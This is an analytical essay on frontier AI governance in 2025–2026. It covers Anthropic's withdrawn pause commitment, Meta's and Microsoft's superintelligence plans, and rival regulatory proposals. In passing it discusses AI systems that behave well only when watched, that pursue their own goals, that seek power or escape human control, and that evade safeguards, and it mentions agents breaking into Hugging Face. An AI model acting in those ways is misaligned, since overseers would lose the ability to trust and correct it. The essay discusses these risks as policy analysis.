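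Anthropic gave a fuller account in its announcement. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the thresholds were hard to judge. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that better models had appeared by the time the trials finished. US policy had also shifted toward competitiveness and growth. Some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone. The research institute RAND had concluded that security able to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that compliance was easy, but it decided that this would go against the purpose of the policy.

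Some of this is persuasive, since a company that cannot tell whether it has crossed a line will have trouble using the line to convince anyone else. But the old policy already required Anthropic to pause if its safeguards were not ready. If the safeguards might be impossible, the pause could be very long, and Anthropic decided that it would not accept such a pause alone. Anthropic also already had rivals in 2023, and its promise to stop regardless of what they did was valuable mostly because they might continue.

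### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's clauses

Before Anthropic removed its promise to pause, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already said that their safeguards could depend on their rivals'. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind was vaguer in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, writing that some precautions do society much less good unless all the relevant developers take them, and that it might not adopt them unless others did. A footnote in Anthropic's own 2024 policy also let it consider lower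 safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent ones.

OpenAI's clause is the strictest of these on paper, because its ordinary requirements apply until a competitor does something reckless. Anthropic's version 3.0 needs no such event. But OpenAI decides for itself whether its conditions are met, and its safeguards only have to be stronger than those of the developer that provoked the change, which is a low standard if that developer has almost none.

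### Broken promise, admission or positioning

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its word. In a second post on the policy, he points out that many people had relied on the promise when making important decisions, and he advises reading the new version as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Anthropic's defenders can answer that it always called the policy a living document. Holden Karnofsky, who later joined the company, had described such policies similarly before the change. His *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024) compares them to a "minimum viable product", which a company releases early and then improves. This is a good defense of adjusting a threshold or a testing schedule, but a poor one of removing the pause, because the pause was the part of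 the policy that would have required the largest sacrifice from Anthropic.

Still, Anthropic withdrew the promise openly and before the condition for pausing was met. That is better than leaving the promise on its website and later ignoring it, though it does little for people who joined the company because of the promise.

Others see the change as proof that no company can hold itself to such a promise alone. Kaplan told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* accepts his logic and finds it more worrying than bad faith, since the most safety-focused company in the industry gave up its strongest commitment once keeping it became a disadvantage. Anthropic itself now thinks outside bodies should decide whether a developer's case for safety is good enough. Until then, the analyst Peter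 Wildeford argues, as reported by Mowshowitz, Anthropic should be judged by whether it meets the rules it recommends for everyone, at least while it is ahead. If it does not, he thinks its experiment in governing itself has largely failed.

The least charitable reading is that the warnings and the promise were positioning. Quartz described Amodei's January essay as a warning "delivered from a podium built out of venture capital". The essay said that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026" than in 2023, yet four weeks later Anthropic dropped the promise it had made in 2023. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it made the promise and $380 billion when it withdrew it, but does not claim that one caused the other. The funding round at $380 billion closed on February 12, while the promise still stood, which complicates the idea that Anthropic dropped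 it to raise money. Investors may have known that the promise would be withdrawn, or they may not have cared. Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares jumped when it announced its voluntary delay in November.

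## Meta and Microsoft on what kind of superintelligence to build

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI have talked more about what to build, while OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly discussed restraint as a question of when to stop. Zuckerberg wants to give everyone a "personal superintelligence" so that no small group controls the technology. Suleyman wants to build a "humanist superintelligence" that would be very capable but have little freedom to act by itself. Each says his version would be safer than what competitors are building, and each announced it while his company was trying to catch up with them.

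### Meta's changing position on open release

In an Instagram video on January 18, 2024, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would build AGI. He wrote in the caption, quoted by VentureBeat, that Meta's long-term vision was to "build general intelligence, open source it responsibly" and make it widely available. Releasing a model openly usually means publishing its weights, so that anyone can download, modify and run it on their own computers. Nover observed in *Why Meta opened up* that many companies wanted to build AGI but only Zuckerberg said he wanted to make it open source.

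Meta had previously shown little interest in AGI. Jerome Pesenti, its vice president of AI until 2022, had dismissed the idea as "technobabble", as Kahn (2024) recalls in *Mark Zuckerberg just escalated the war for AI talent*. Kahn thought Zuckerberg was mainly trying to recruit researchers, and Zuckerberg came close to agreeing when he told The Verge that many of the best researchers want to work on more ambitious problems. He also announced that Meta would have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which attracted the same researchers because they were scarce. Even then, in an interview that day, he would not commit to releasing an AGI openly if Meta built one.

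Later in 2024, Zuckerberg argued that open models would be safer than closed ones. If everyone has models of about the same quality, he wrote, governments and large institutions can keep bad actors in check because they have more computing power. Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* compares this with what he wrote a year later. Zuckerberg also pointed out that releasing the Llama models did not reduce Meta's revenue, whereas it would for a company that sold access to its models.

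He was more cautious in his July 30, 2025 letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, writing that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that new safety concerns meant Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source." Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, took this as a sign that Meta might be retreating from open release. *Zuckerberg signals Meta won't open source all of its 'superintelligence' AI models* offers a commercial explanation. Closed models are easier to make money from, and Meta, which had begun to feel that it was falling behind, had started a push toward AGI that June with an investment of more than $14 billion.

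A year later Meta changed course again. On August 10, 2026, Zuckerberg wrote that it would resume releasing "some open source models". Meta published the weights of one, Muse Glimmer, and planned to release those of Muse Spark 1.2, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Fortune's *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (2026) connects the return to competition with Chinese companies, whose open models had become very good. Meta's position in the market explains the two changes better than fear of misuse does. If that fear had been the main reason for caution in 2025, Meta would likely have been more cautious in 2026, when models were far more capable. Still, the word "some" leaves Meta free to withhold a model that it considers dangerous.

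The goal also suits Meta's existing business. In the 2025 letter, Zuckerberg predicted that people would spend less time in productivity software and more time "creating and connecting", and that devices such as smart glasses would become their main computers. Meta sells smart glasses and runs social networks, while Microsoft and Google sell productivity software. In *Mark Zuckerberg is pouring billions of dollars into AI 'superintelligence'*, Goldman (2025) found the pitch underwhelming for the money involved and close to what Meta already did. The advertising trade publication PPC Land noted that Zuckerberg did not mention advertising in his 6,500-word essay of August 2026.

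By then Meta had to justify a great deal of spending. In early 2024 it warned that its AI plans could cost more than $30 billion a year, Sternlicht (2024) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg explained how Meta will crush Google and Microsoft at AI*. A year later Zuckerberg told investors to expect hundreds of billions in spending on AI infrastructure over time, and Meta's shares rose by as much as 4.5 percent, according to Fortune (2025). Daly, in *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, calls the August essay "a capital expenditure plan in search of a philosophy". This is unfair because Zuckerberg had been developing the philosophy since at least 2024, but the essay does include a long defense of data centers. He writes that tax revenue from Meta's investment had paid for a $50,000 bonus for teachers in one Louisiana parish.

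### The case for spreading superintelligence

Zuckerberg made his fullest case in a Wall Street Journal article on July 28, 2026, and in Meta's August essay *The Future is for Everyone*. According to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026), he wrote in the article that the question was no longer whether superintelligence would exist but "who will have access to it".

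He argues that because people disagree about what is good, a single superintelligence would have to favor some people's values over others'. It could not be benevolent to everyone, however well its makers had aligned it. Whoever controlled it would also have more power than anyone could check. He therefore wants as many people and businesses as possible to have their own agents, which would compete with and restrain one another as companies, voters and branches of government do.

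He illustrates this with a superintelligent lawyer. If only one person had one, they could win in court even when they were in the wrong. If everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are now, when one side can often afford better lawyers. Similarly, one person with a superhuman hacking system could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own software.

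Zuckerberg is right that aligning an AI system doesn't settle whose values it should serve, and many people who worry about AI share his fear of concentrated power. He also has some evidence that open models help with cybersecurity. He writes that open models helped with the repairs after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. A defender who depends on a closed model can lose access to it or find that it refuses to discuss attacks.

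But Zuckerberg's examples compare one person having superintelligence with everyone having it, and leave out the arrangement that already exists. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, while OpenAI keeps the weights, watches for misuse and can close accounts, so access is wide but not open in his sense. Wide access can also be unequal. Meta plans to offer free versions and to sell additional computing power by auction, so a rich litigant could still buy a better-prepared lawyer.

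Zuckerberg's argument about misuse also depends on inequality. He expects defenders to win because they will have more computing power than attackers, and in some cases better models. He proposes that laboratories give the government copies of new models partway through training, along with engineers, so that it can repair critical systems before the public gets the finished model. This would give defenders a useful head start in repairing software. It would also make access unequal, which he accepts for the government but resists when a laboratory wants to keep its best model to itself.

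### What else wide access would spread

Anything that lets more people defend themselves may also let more people attack. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* explains that once a model's weights are open, no company can monitor, restrict or recall it. Dario Amodei and others who wanted tighter control feared that dangerous abilities would spread faster than anyone could contain them.

This matters more for biology than for lawsuits, as an example with invented numbers shows. If a model has a billion users and one in ten million wants to make a biological weapon, that is 100 people. If the company runs the model on its own computers and stops 95 percent of these people, five remain. If it publishes the weights, all 100 can remove the safeguards and work unobserved. Most would still fail, since making a weapon takes materials and laboratory skill, but one success could be enough. Giving everyone else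 the same model would not protect them as quickly as a software update protects a computer, because a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and given to people.

Zuckerberg admits there is little precedent for judging this risk. He notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, and he would rather control physical materials than knowledge. Both points are reasonable. He adds that "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge", society should adjust its strategy. A company can block requests to a model it hosts or switch the model off, but it cannot take back weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Releasing weights is therefore hardest to defend where the first serious misuse could do very great harm.

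The best reply is that Meta's restraint might not achieve much. In July 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3, which anyone could download, nearly matched the best closed models. If an equally dangerous model is already available, publishing another adds little risk and may help defenders. This argument supports releasing models that are no better than existing open ones, but not being the first to release a new dangerous ability.

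Other critics doubt that Meta would be giving power away. Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg's AI Future* shares Zuckerberg's concern about concentrated power but argues that "access is not power", since people who use an agent supplied by one of the world's largest platforms don't control it. Zuckerberg promises a private mode in which even Meta cannot see a user's information. That would help protect against surveillance, but Meta would still decide how the agent behaves and what it costs. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute told Fortune (2026) that Meta's path was one of "human replacement and disempowerment" and asked governments to arrange a pause.

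Zuckerberg responds to concerns about his own power by giving Meta's board a new role: approving the safety criteria for releasing models and reviewing whether each release meets them. That is more than many companies offer, and he says that nobody, including himself, should decide alone. But he acknowledges in the essay that Meta is a founder-controlled company. He controls it through his voting shares, so directors who refused a release would depend on him for their seats. A critic in Tech Policy Press contrasts his words about absolute power with the layoffs he ordered in 2023, and wonders how many of the people who worked on responsibility at Meta are still there.

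Zuckerberg also has an unusual view of alignment. Meta wants each agent to share its user's goals, within legal and safety limits, rather than the company's. He reasons that people will not trust an agent that works against them, so if billions of people use and scrutinize their agents, developers must have solved alignment. But popularity is weak evidence of alignment, because users will notice when an agent books the wrong flight but probably not when it behaves well only because it is being watched. And if a user is dangerous, an agent that shares that user's goals more closely increases the danger.

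### Zuckerberg's answer to calls for a slowdown

When Amodei called on the industry to slow down in September 2026, Zuckerberg replied on X that every laboratory already had "the responsibility and incentive" to go as slowly as safety required. He said that Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to work on safety and security, and that "we didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would" (ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). Mathur's *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (2026) reports that he also supported independent evaluators, so he was rejecting coordination on speed more than outside scrutiny.

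The delay is evidence that a company can hold back a product without an agreement. In August he had written that a lead of even two months was "incredibly valuable", which suggests that a delay of several months was a sacrifice for Meta. But Meta had struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, so it was not giving up first place. Delaying a release is also different from slowing research. Meta could keep training the next model while it made Muse safer, and Amodei was worried about how fast the models themselves were improving.

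Zuckerberg's two incentives are that customers avoid agents they can't trust and that companies are liable for harm. These should work fairly well against ordinary failures, such as an agent that leaks private messages, but they work less well against a catastrophe, because a company cannot pay more in damages than it is worth and the victims may never have been its customers.

He also said that Meta had committed the "significant majority" of its computing power to serving people instead of racing toward recursive self-improvement. In August he had been less critical of self-improvement, writing that any lab that did not devote substantial computing power to it would "inherently fall behind". The two statements are compatible because he planned for Meta to do both. His aim was to keep most of the world's machine intelligence working on goals that people had set.

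Zuckerberg's own example shows why a share of computing power may not achieve this. He imagines a self-improving system that learns to get 100 times as much intelligence from each unit of power. If Meta gave that system 10 percent of its computing capacity and used the other 90 percent for customers at the old efficiency, the system would have about eleven times as much effective intelligence as all the customers' agents combined. Meta could restore the balance by using the new methods for its customers too, and would have a strong commercial reason to do so. But the customers' agents would then run on designs from a system that, in his words, was "directing and advancing its own goals".

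### Suleyman's limits on superintelligence

Suleyman wants to avoid building a system of that kind. Until autumn 2025, Microsoft could not have built one anyway, because its contract with OpenAI barred it from pursuing AGI on its own and capped the size of the models it could train. Suleyman told Fortune (2025) that this was "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's scale. The companies signed a new contract in late October, and on November 6 he announced a superintelligence team. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) described it as an attempt to catch up in a crowded race. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), Suleyman rejected "narratives about a race to AGI", but he also mentioned a new computing cluster and invited ambitious people to apply for jobs.

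He was blunter about the danger than most people in his position. He wrote that nobody he had met had a reassuring answer to how to contain (secure and control) or align a system designed to keep getting smarter than people. He therefore proposed systems that address particular problems and tend to specialize in one field, with "real restrictions on autonomy". In *Toward Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), an article for Project Syndicate, he argued against a system that could improve endlessly "for whatever purpose it might eventually arrive at". Together, these positions would limit how much a system does without people, whether it can improve itself, and whether it can choose its own purposes.

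Very high ability does not always require any of these. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades without choosing what to do next or redesigning themselves. Suleyman's main example is medical. Microsoft's MAI-DxO system solved 85 percent of a set of very difficult diagnostic cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, while doctors solved at most about 20 percent. A hospital could use such a system to suggest a diagnosis and leave the decision to a doctor.

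MAI-DxO is a less narrow example than it looks, however, because it is an "orchestrator", software that coordinates general-purpose language models. Its medical skill depends on models that can also write code or plan a trip. Suleyman also wants to give everyone an AI companion that helps them learn, get things done and think through ideas. Such a companion would have to be good at almost everything, and it is hard to see how its abilities would differ from those of Zuckerberg's personal agent.

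Limits on autonomy would reduce everyday usefulness the most. Companies want agents that can finish a long job alone, and an agent that needs approval at every step has to keep waiting for a person. Suleyman did not say how long a system might work unsupervised or which actions would need permission, so it is difficult to tell which products his principle would rule out.

Giving up self-improvement would do more for safety. Suleyman points out that developers would have to contain and align a self-improving system "constantly, in perpetuity", because a test of today's version might reveal little about tomorrow's. If people approve each new version, they have time to test it. But research would be slower, and Zuckerberg's warning about falling behind would apply to Microsoft as well. Suleyman acknowledges that less safe kinds of superintelligence might develop faster, and writes that solving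 this would take coordination among companies and governments.

Forbidding an AI system to choose its own purposes may be the safeguard that protects people least, even though it sounds like the strongest. A system that does only what people ask still has to choose intermediate steps, and these could include seeking power, which worries pessimists such as Yudkowsky.

Suleyman told Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission". In December 2025 he went further and told Bloomberg that Microsoft would stop developing a system that might escape human control. This conditional commitment is broad if Microsoft takes it literally, because he says nobody can rule that out for a self-improving superintelligence. But he did not name a test for deciding when to stop, or anyone outside Microsoft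 who would apply one.

The promise also covers only what Microsoft builds. Microsoft still has a license to OpenAI's models and receives a share of OpenAI's revenue, and OpenAI is trying to build the general, highly autonomous systems that Suleyman rejects. If his limits make Microsoft's own models less competitive, the company can sell OpenAI's. Microsoft would therefore lose less by holding back than Anthropic would, which perhaps makes its restraint more likely to last, but that restraint also does less to keep dangerous systems from being built.

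### Nadella on AGI and on pacing

Nadella has shown less interest than Suleyman in superintelligence as a goal. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in February 2025, he dismissed companies' own announcements of AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". He said a better test would be whether the economy was growing at 10 percent a year. At that rate an economy doubles in about seven years, compared with about 23 years at 3 percent.

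A company can't easily pass Nadella's test by choosing a convenient definition of AGI. The test also suited Microsoft, whose contract with OpenAI still contained the AGI clause. Because it measures benefits, it would give little warning of danger. A system could gain the ability to attack power grids or escape its developers' control years before businesses had reorganized enough to grow at 10 percent, and they might never grow that fast.

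Nadella took the risks seriously despite his doubts about the term. On September 13, 2026, the day after Amodei's essay, he called for "deliberate pacing" to get alignment right, Asianet Newsable reported. He also supported independent auditors and announced a code of conduct for Microsoft's own models. But he wanted open and closed models to thrive together, and wrote that the technology "cannot be controlled by a handful of entities", according to The Indian Express. He added that every organization should be able to keep improving its own models, with weights it controls, without depending on any one provider.

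This would benefit Microsoft, which rents computing power to businesses and could sell them the means to build those models. Whether it is compatible with pacing depends on what the businesses do. A bank that adapts an existing model to its own records does not advance the frontier, and thousands of companies could do the same while the leading laboratories slowed down. But if open models stay close to the frontier and many organizations can keep making them more capable, a slowdown would require far more than a handful of companies to agree.

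## Three proposals for regulating frontier AI in mid-2026

In June and July 2026, Amodei, Altman and Hassabis each published a plan to put their companies' most capable models under outside control. Amodei proposed a federal agency like the one that certifies aircraft. Altman proposed an international forum modeled partly on the nuclear inspectorate, and Hassabis proposed an industry-funded standards body like the one that supervises American stockbrokers. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* observed that the three had never agreed so closely in writing. Critics suspected that such rules would mainly protect the companies asking for them.

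### Washington had already stepped in

By then the US government was restricting frontier models case by case. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had alarmed officials with its potential to harm computer security. In June the Commerce Department limited foreign access to two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company had to withdraw both temporarily. OpenAI agreed to offer its GPT-5.6 models first to government-approved partners, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). The Trump administration still publicly opposed "an FDA for AI", an agency that would license models as the Food and Drug Administration licenses drugs. But Axios reported that officials privately thought some government involvement was unavoidable.

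These interventions gave the companies a commercial reason to want rules. A company can prepare for a published test, but not for an order that suddenly shuts out its foreign customers. Wanting predictable treatment could explain much of the three men's new agreement, whether or not they feared catastrophe or wanted to hold back smaller rivals.

Anthropic had its own reasons to be wary of officials. Earlier in the year it had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. The Star's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) adds that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and did not answer Reuters' question about the timing of its proposal.

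### Amodei's aviation agency

Anthropic had until then asked mainly for transparency laws, which make developers publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explained that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. After Mythos Preview, he thought it was time for binding rules. He compared frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs, and wanted the government to be able to block or reverse the release of an unsafe model.

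Outside evaluators would test models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. The evaluators could work for a government agency or for private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects.

Anthropic (2026) gave the details in its Advanced AI Framework, which it released with the essay. The rules would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and regularly have an independent evaluator check it. An evaluator that depends on one developer for its fees has a reason to be lenient, so Anthropic suggests paying evaluators from a common industry fund and, when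 the stakes are high, randomly assigning highly rated ones.

Anthropic's framework resembles aviation regulation less than the essay does. Axios described Amodei's agency as able to block a release "from Day 1", but Anthropic presents the blocking power as a range of options and writes that policymakers "could begin with a lighter-touch model". The framework does not clearly require an outside evaluator to finish assessing a model before it goes on sale. The agency would review the published reports. If it found a violation, it could fine the developer, forbid further releases until the developer corrected the problem, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use.

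Anthropic also suggests limits on the agency. The agency might have to sue before imposing any penalty, and it might be barred from acting on its own view that a model is dangerous if the reports were in order and neither the developer nor the evaluator had found a significant risk. Such limits would protect a developer from a hostile administration, but they would also keep the agency from acting on a danger that only it had noticed.

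### Hassabis's standards body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed a Standards Body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that brokerage firms fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees. The Standards Body's board would include independent experts and open-source representatives. The industry would probably provide most of its funding, because it would need a lot of computing power and staff whom the laboratories also want to hire.

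The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough would count as "Frontier-class", regardless of its country of origin or whether its weights were public. At first, developers would submit these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, a Frontier-class model would have to pass them before release in the United States.

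Hassabis did not say who would decide that the tests were reliable. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that Bengio, who now directs research at the nonprofit LawZero, understood the practical case for starting with a voluntary system but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory one. Without one, companies could prolong the voluntary stage by disputing the tests.

The threshold might also exempt dangerous models from testing. Hassabis wants the Standards Body to update its benchmarks as AI improves. If the score needed to count as "Frontier-class" rises with the best models, the first model able to help someone make a biological weapon will need testing, but a startup's equally capable model two years later may not.

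Kahn gives several reasons to doubt FINRA as a model. FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", but did not apply the label to any firm in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms in securities cases, found at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to follow the rules properly.

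Hassabis's plan was still the most popular of the three. Nadella and Suleyman endorsed it, and Altman and Musk called it thoughtful. Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for a similar body under the SEC, and that the White House was reviewing it. Hassabis said in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that he hoped to see his proposed body working before the end of the year.

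### Hassabis on slowing down

Hassabis also argued in the essay for more time. He wrote that developers were in an "extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race" and that AI was advancing faster than anyone's understanding of it. He was confident that people could solve the technical problems, but "only if we give ourselves the time and space", which he thought they were not doing. If the danger became serious enough, the Standards Body could coordinate a slowdown among the frontier laboratories.

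Hassabis did not promise that Google would slow down alone, and he did not say what evidence should trigger a joint slowdown or who would judge it. There are good reasons to give the job to a federally supervised body, which could include competitors and whose decisions would presumably be easier to defend in court than a private pact of the kind alleged in the consumers' lawsuit that September. But the only firm power Hassabis gives the body is over releases in the American market, so a developer could hold back one model and carry on training the next. As Kahn points out, a government could also build a model for its own military without needing permission to sell it.

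Google's conduct that month is mixed evidence of restraint. A week after the essay, it announced three new Gemini models and limited access to one, designed for finding and repairing software flaws, to governments and trusted partners. It was also holding back its flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, but Bloomberg attributed that delay to disappointing results on programming tests.

### Altman's international forum

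Altman took his idea to the G7 summit in Evian, France, in June. "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," he told the leaders, according to TAG24's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman urges G7 leaders to "not cede responsibilities"*. On July 1 he set out the plan in the Financial Times. A US-led international forum would set safety standards, analyze AI's abilities and risks, and make the technology available to countries and companies that followed the rules. He hoped it would also protect laboratories from commercial pressures "that can lead to unsafe racing".

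In *هكذا يمكن أن نجعل الذكاء الاصطناعي آمناً للجميع*, an Arabic translation of the article, Altman (2026) describes countries joining by obeying the forum's rules, while companies in those countries undergo regular audits and certification in return for reliable access to advanced systems. That access would give a country that buys its AI from abroad a strong reason to comply. It is much less clear what OpenAI, which makes its own models, would lose by breaking the rules, unless member countries shut it out of their markets.

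Altman did not define the models he meant, list the tests or say who would pay. He named the International Atomic Energy Agency, aviation safety rules and financial standards as precedents. The agency's inspectors can visit a uranium enrichment plant, but SiliconANGLE notes that outsiders can see very little of what a company trains in its data centers. ECO's *O plano de Sam Altman para "tornar a IA segura para todos"* (2026) also says his wish to share AI with the whole world is hard to reconcile with his wish for Washington to lead.

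| | Amodei | Hassabis | Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A federal agency, perhaps through the courts | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | A US-led forum of governments, experts and others |
| What evaluators test | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, automated research | Dangerous abilities, deception, evasion of safeguards | Not stated |
| What happens on failure | Fines, bans on further releases, limits on models in use | Nothing binding at first; later, no release in the US | Loss of access to advanced systems |
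| Who pays | Developers, perhaps through a common fund, or government | Mostly the industry | Not stated |
| Which models | Above 10²⁵ operations, from developers with large revenue or research budgets | Any that pass a benchmark threshold | "Advanced" ones, not defined |

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published a month before Altman's article, answered some of these questions for the United States. It proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI would recommend changes but "not … approve or block deployments". If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

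So a company could lawfully release an untested model whenever CAISI had too few staff. That was a realistic prospect in July, when CAISI's director resigned after about three months. The administration had already replaced its first choice for the job because he had once worked for Anthropic. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) reported that the administration had also given the National Security Agency the task of evaluating risks.

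Altman wrote in the Financial Times that "citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules" (quoted by the blogger Reece, 2026). Under OpenAI's domestic plan, those representatives could require tests, audits and disclosure, but the developer would still decide whether to release the model.

### How rules can protect the companies they restrain

Regulation usually has fixed costs, which are hardest on small companies. Suppose that tests, audits and lawyers cost any AI developer $20 million a year. For Anthropic, whose annualized revenue had reached about $65 billion by the summer, that is 0.03 percent of revenue. For a startup with revenue of $40 million, it is half. If the startup gives up, Anthropic has one less competitor at very little expense. Some of the spending may not improve safety. Amodei writes that under a fixed list of requirements, the ones that matter very little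 can take up 95 percent of a company's compliance work.

Established companies can also benefit by helping to write the tests. They can favor procedures they already follow and tests their models already pass, and a newcomer with a different method may then have to do extra work to show that it meets the standard. Hassabis proposes that the Standards Body develop its first tests in consultation with the frontier laboratories. He hopes it will later develop tests independently and keep them secret, mainly so that developers cannot train their models to pass them.

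FINRA's critics make a different complaint, that it is too gentle with the firms that fund it. Weak rules don't drive startups out, but they can let a large company claim official approval for what it already planned to do. OpenAI's domestic plan is more open to this objection than to the first, because its agency could not block any model, including a small competitor's.

### The case against Anthropic

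David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, made the best-known accusation of capture in October 2025. He wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that hurt startups, according to Pietsch's *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

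By August 2026 Sacks had left the White House and was attacking the idea of any AI agency. He called it "a DMV for AI", after the state motor vehicle offices known for their queues, and argued that models would wait in line for approval while China accepted no such constraints. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* that Sacks summed up the dispute as one between Amodei, who thinks frontier AI is too powerful to hand out widely, and Sacks and his allies, who think it is "too powerful to centralize".

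Yet Sacks saw merit in Hassabis's plan and preferred it to direct government regulation. If he were worried mainly about incumbents writing the rules, he should have been more suspicious of a body they fund. He may have thought a voluntary body could do less harm, but his position suggests that he objects more to government power over AI than to the influence of large companies.

Supporters of open models have a stronger case. Axios reported that Huang organized a letter in July defending open weights, which Google and OpenAI signed. He and Zuckerberg, whose essay appeared four days later, feared that a few gatekeepers would control the technology. Both had commercial reasons to say so, but rules like Anthropic's would treat open models differently. The agency would judge a model as deployed, with its safeguards, so a closed model could pass because of its filters, while an equally capable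 open model might fail because users can remove its filters and the developer cannot recall it.

That difference would help companies that sell closed models, including Anthropic. It also reflects a real difference in danger, so we cannot tell from it alone why Anthropic wants the rule. Amodei has said he wants rules that leave room for open-weight models while addressing their particular risks, but he has not explained how a very capable open model could pass.

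### Replies to the charge

In August Amodei defended Anthropic's approach to regulation in a post on X, responding to Gavin Baker, an investor who had criticized him on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Sacks made his remark about a DMV afterwards. Amodei wrote that Anthropic tried "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller competitors, and pointed to exemptions based on revenue, training costs and capability. Anthropic's June framework would exempt the startup in the example above, with its revenue of $40 million, unless it spent more than $1 billion a year on research. A company that had just passed $500 million would pay 4 percent of its revenue, a far larger share than Anthropic would pay but probably not enough to ruin it. Amodei accepts that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but attributes this to the cost of computing. He is probably right that a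 company able to afford a frontier model could also afford to have it tested.

Kahn defends regulation by comparing AI companies to restaurants. Stuart Russell likes to say that a San Francisco sandwich shop has to follow more rules than OpenAI or Anthropic, and the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison shows that safety rules and competition can coexist, but it is less reassuring about AI because very few companies can train a frontier model, while thousands of people can afford to open a restaurant.

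Support from people with no stake in an AI laboratory is better evidence that the rules have merit. Bengio wants stricter rules than Hassabis proposed. Analysts writing for the Brookings Institution, a think tank, advised the G7 to accept the companies' help with standards only if governments could enforce them. Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys", but his support counts for less because, as Fortune (2025) reported, he is a partner at a firm that has invested in the company. Even disinterested support shows only that a rule may be sensible, and a company can still back a sensible rule for selfish reasons.

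### Telling capture from concern

A company seeking regulatory capture would want rules that apply to its small rivals, tests it can influence, and protection from lawsuits or stricter laws. A sincerely worried company would accept evaluation by a body it does not control and rules that burden it more than its competitors. How a company lobbies once a legislature takes up such a rule is better evidence of its motives than anything it publishes, but the proposals already differ on these points.

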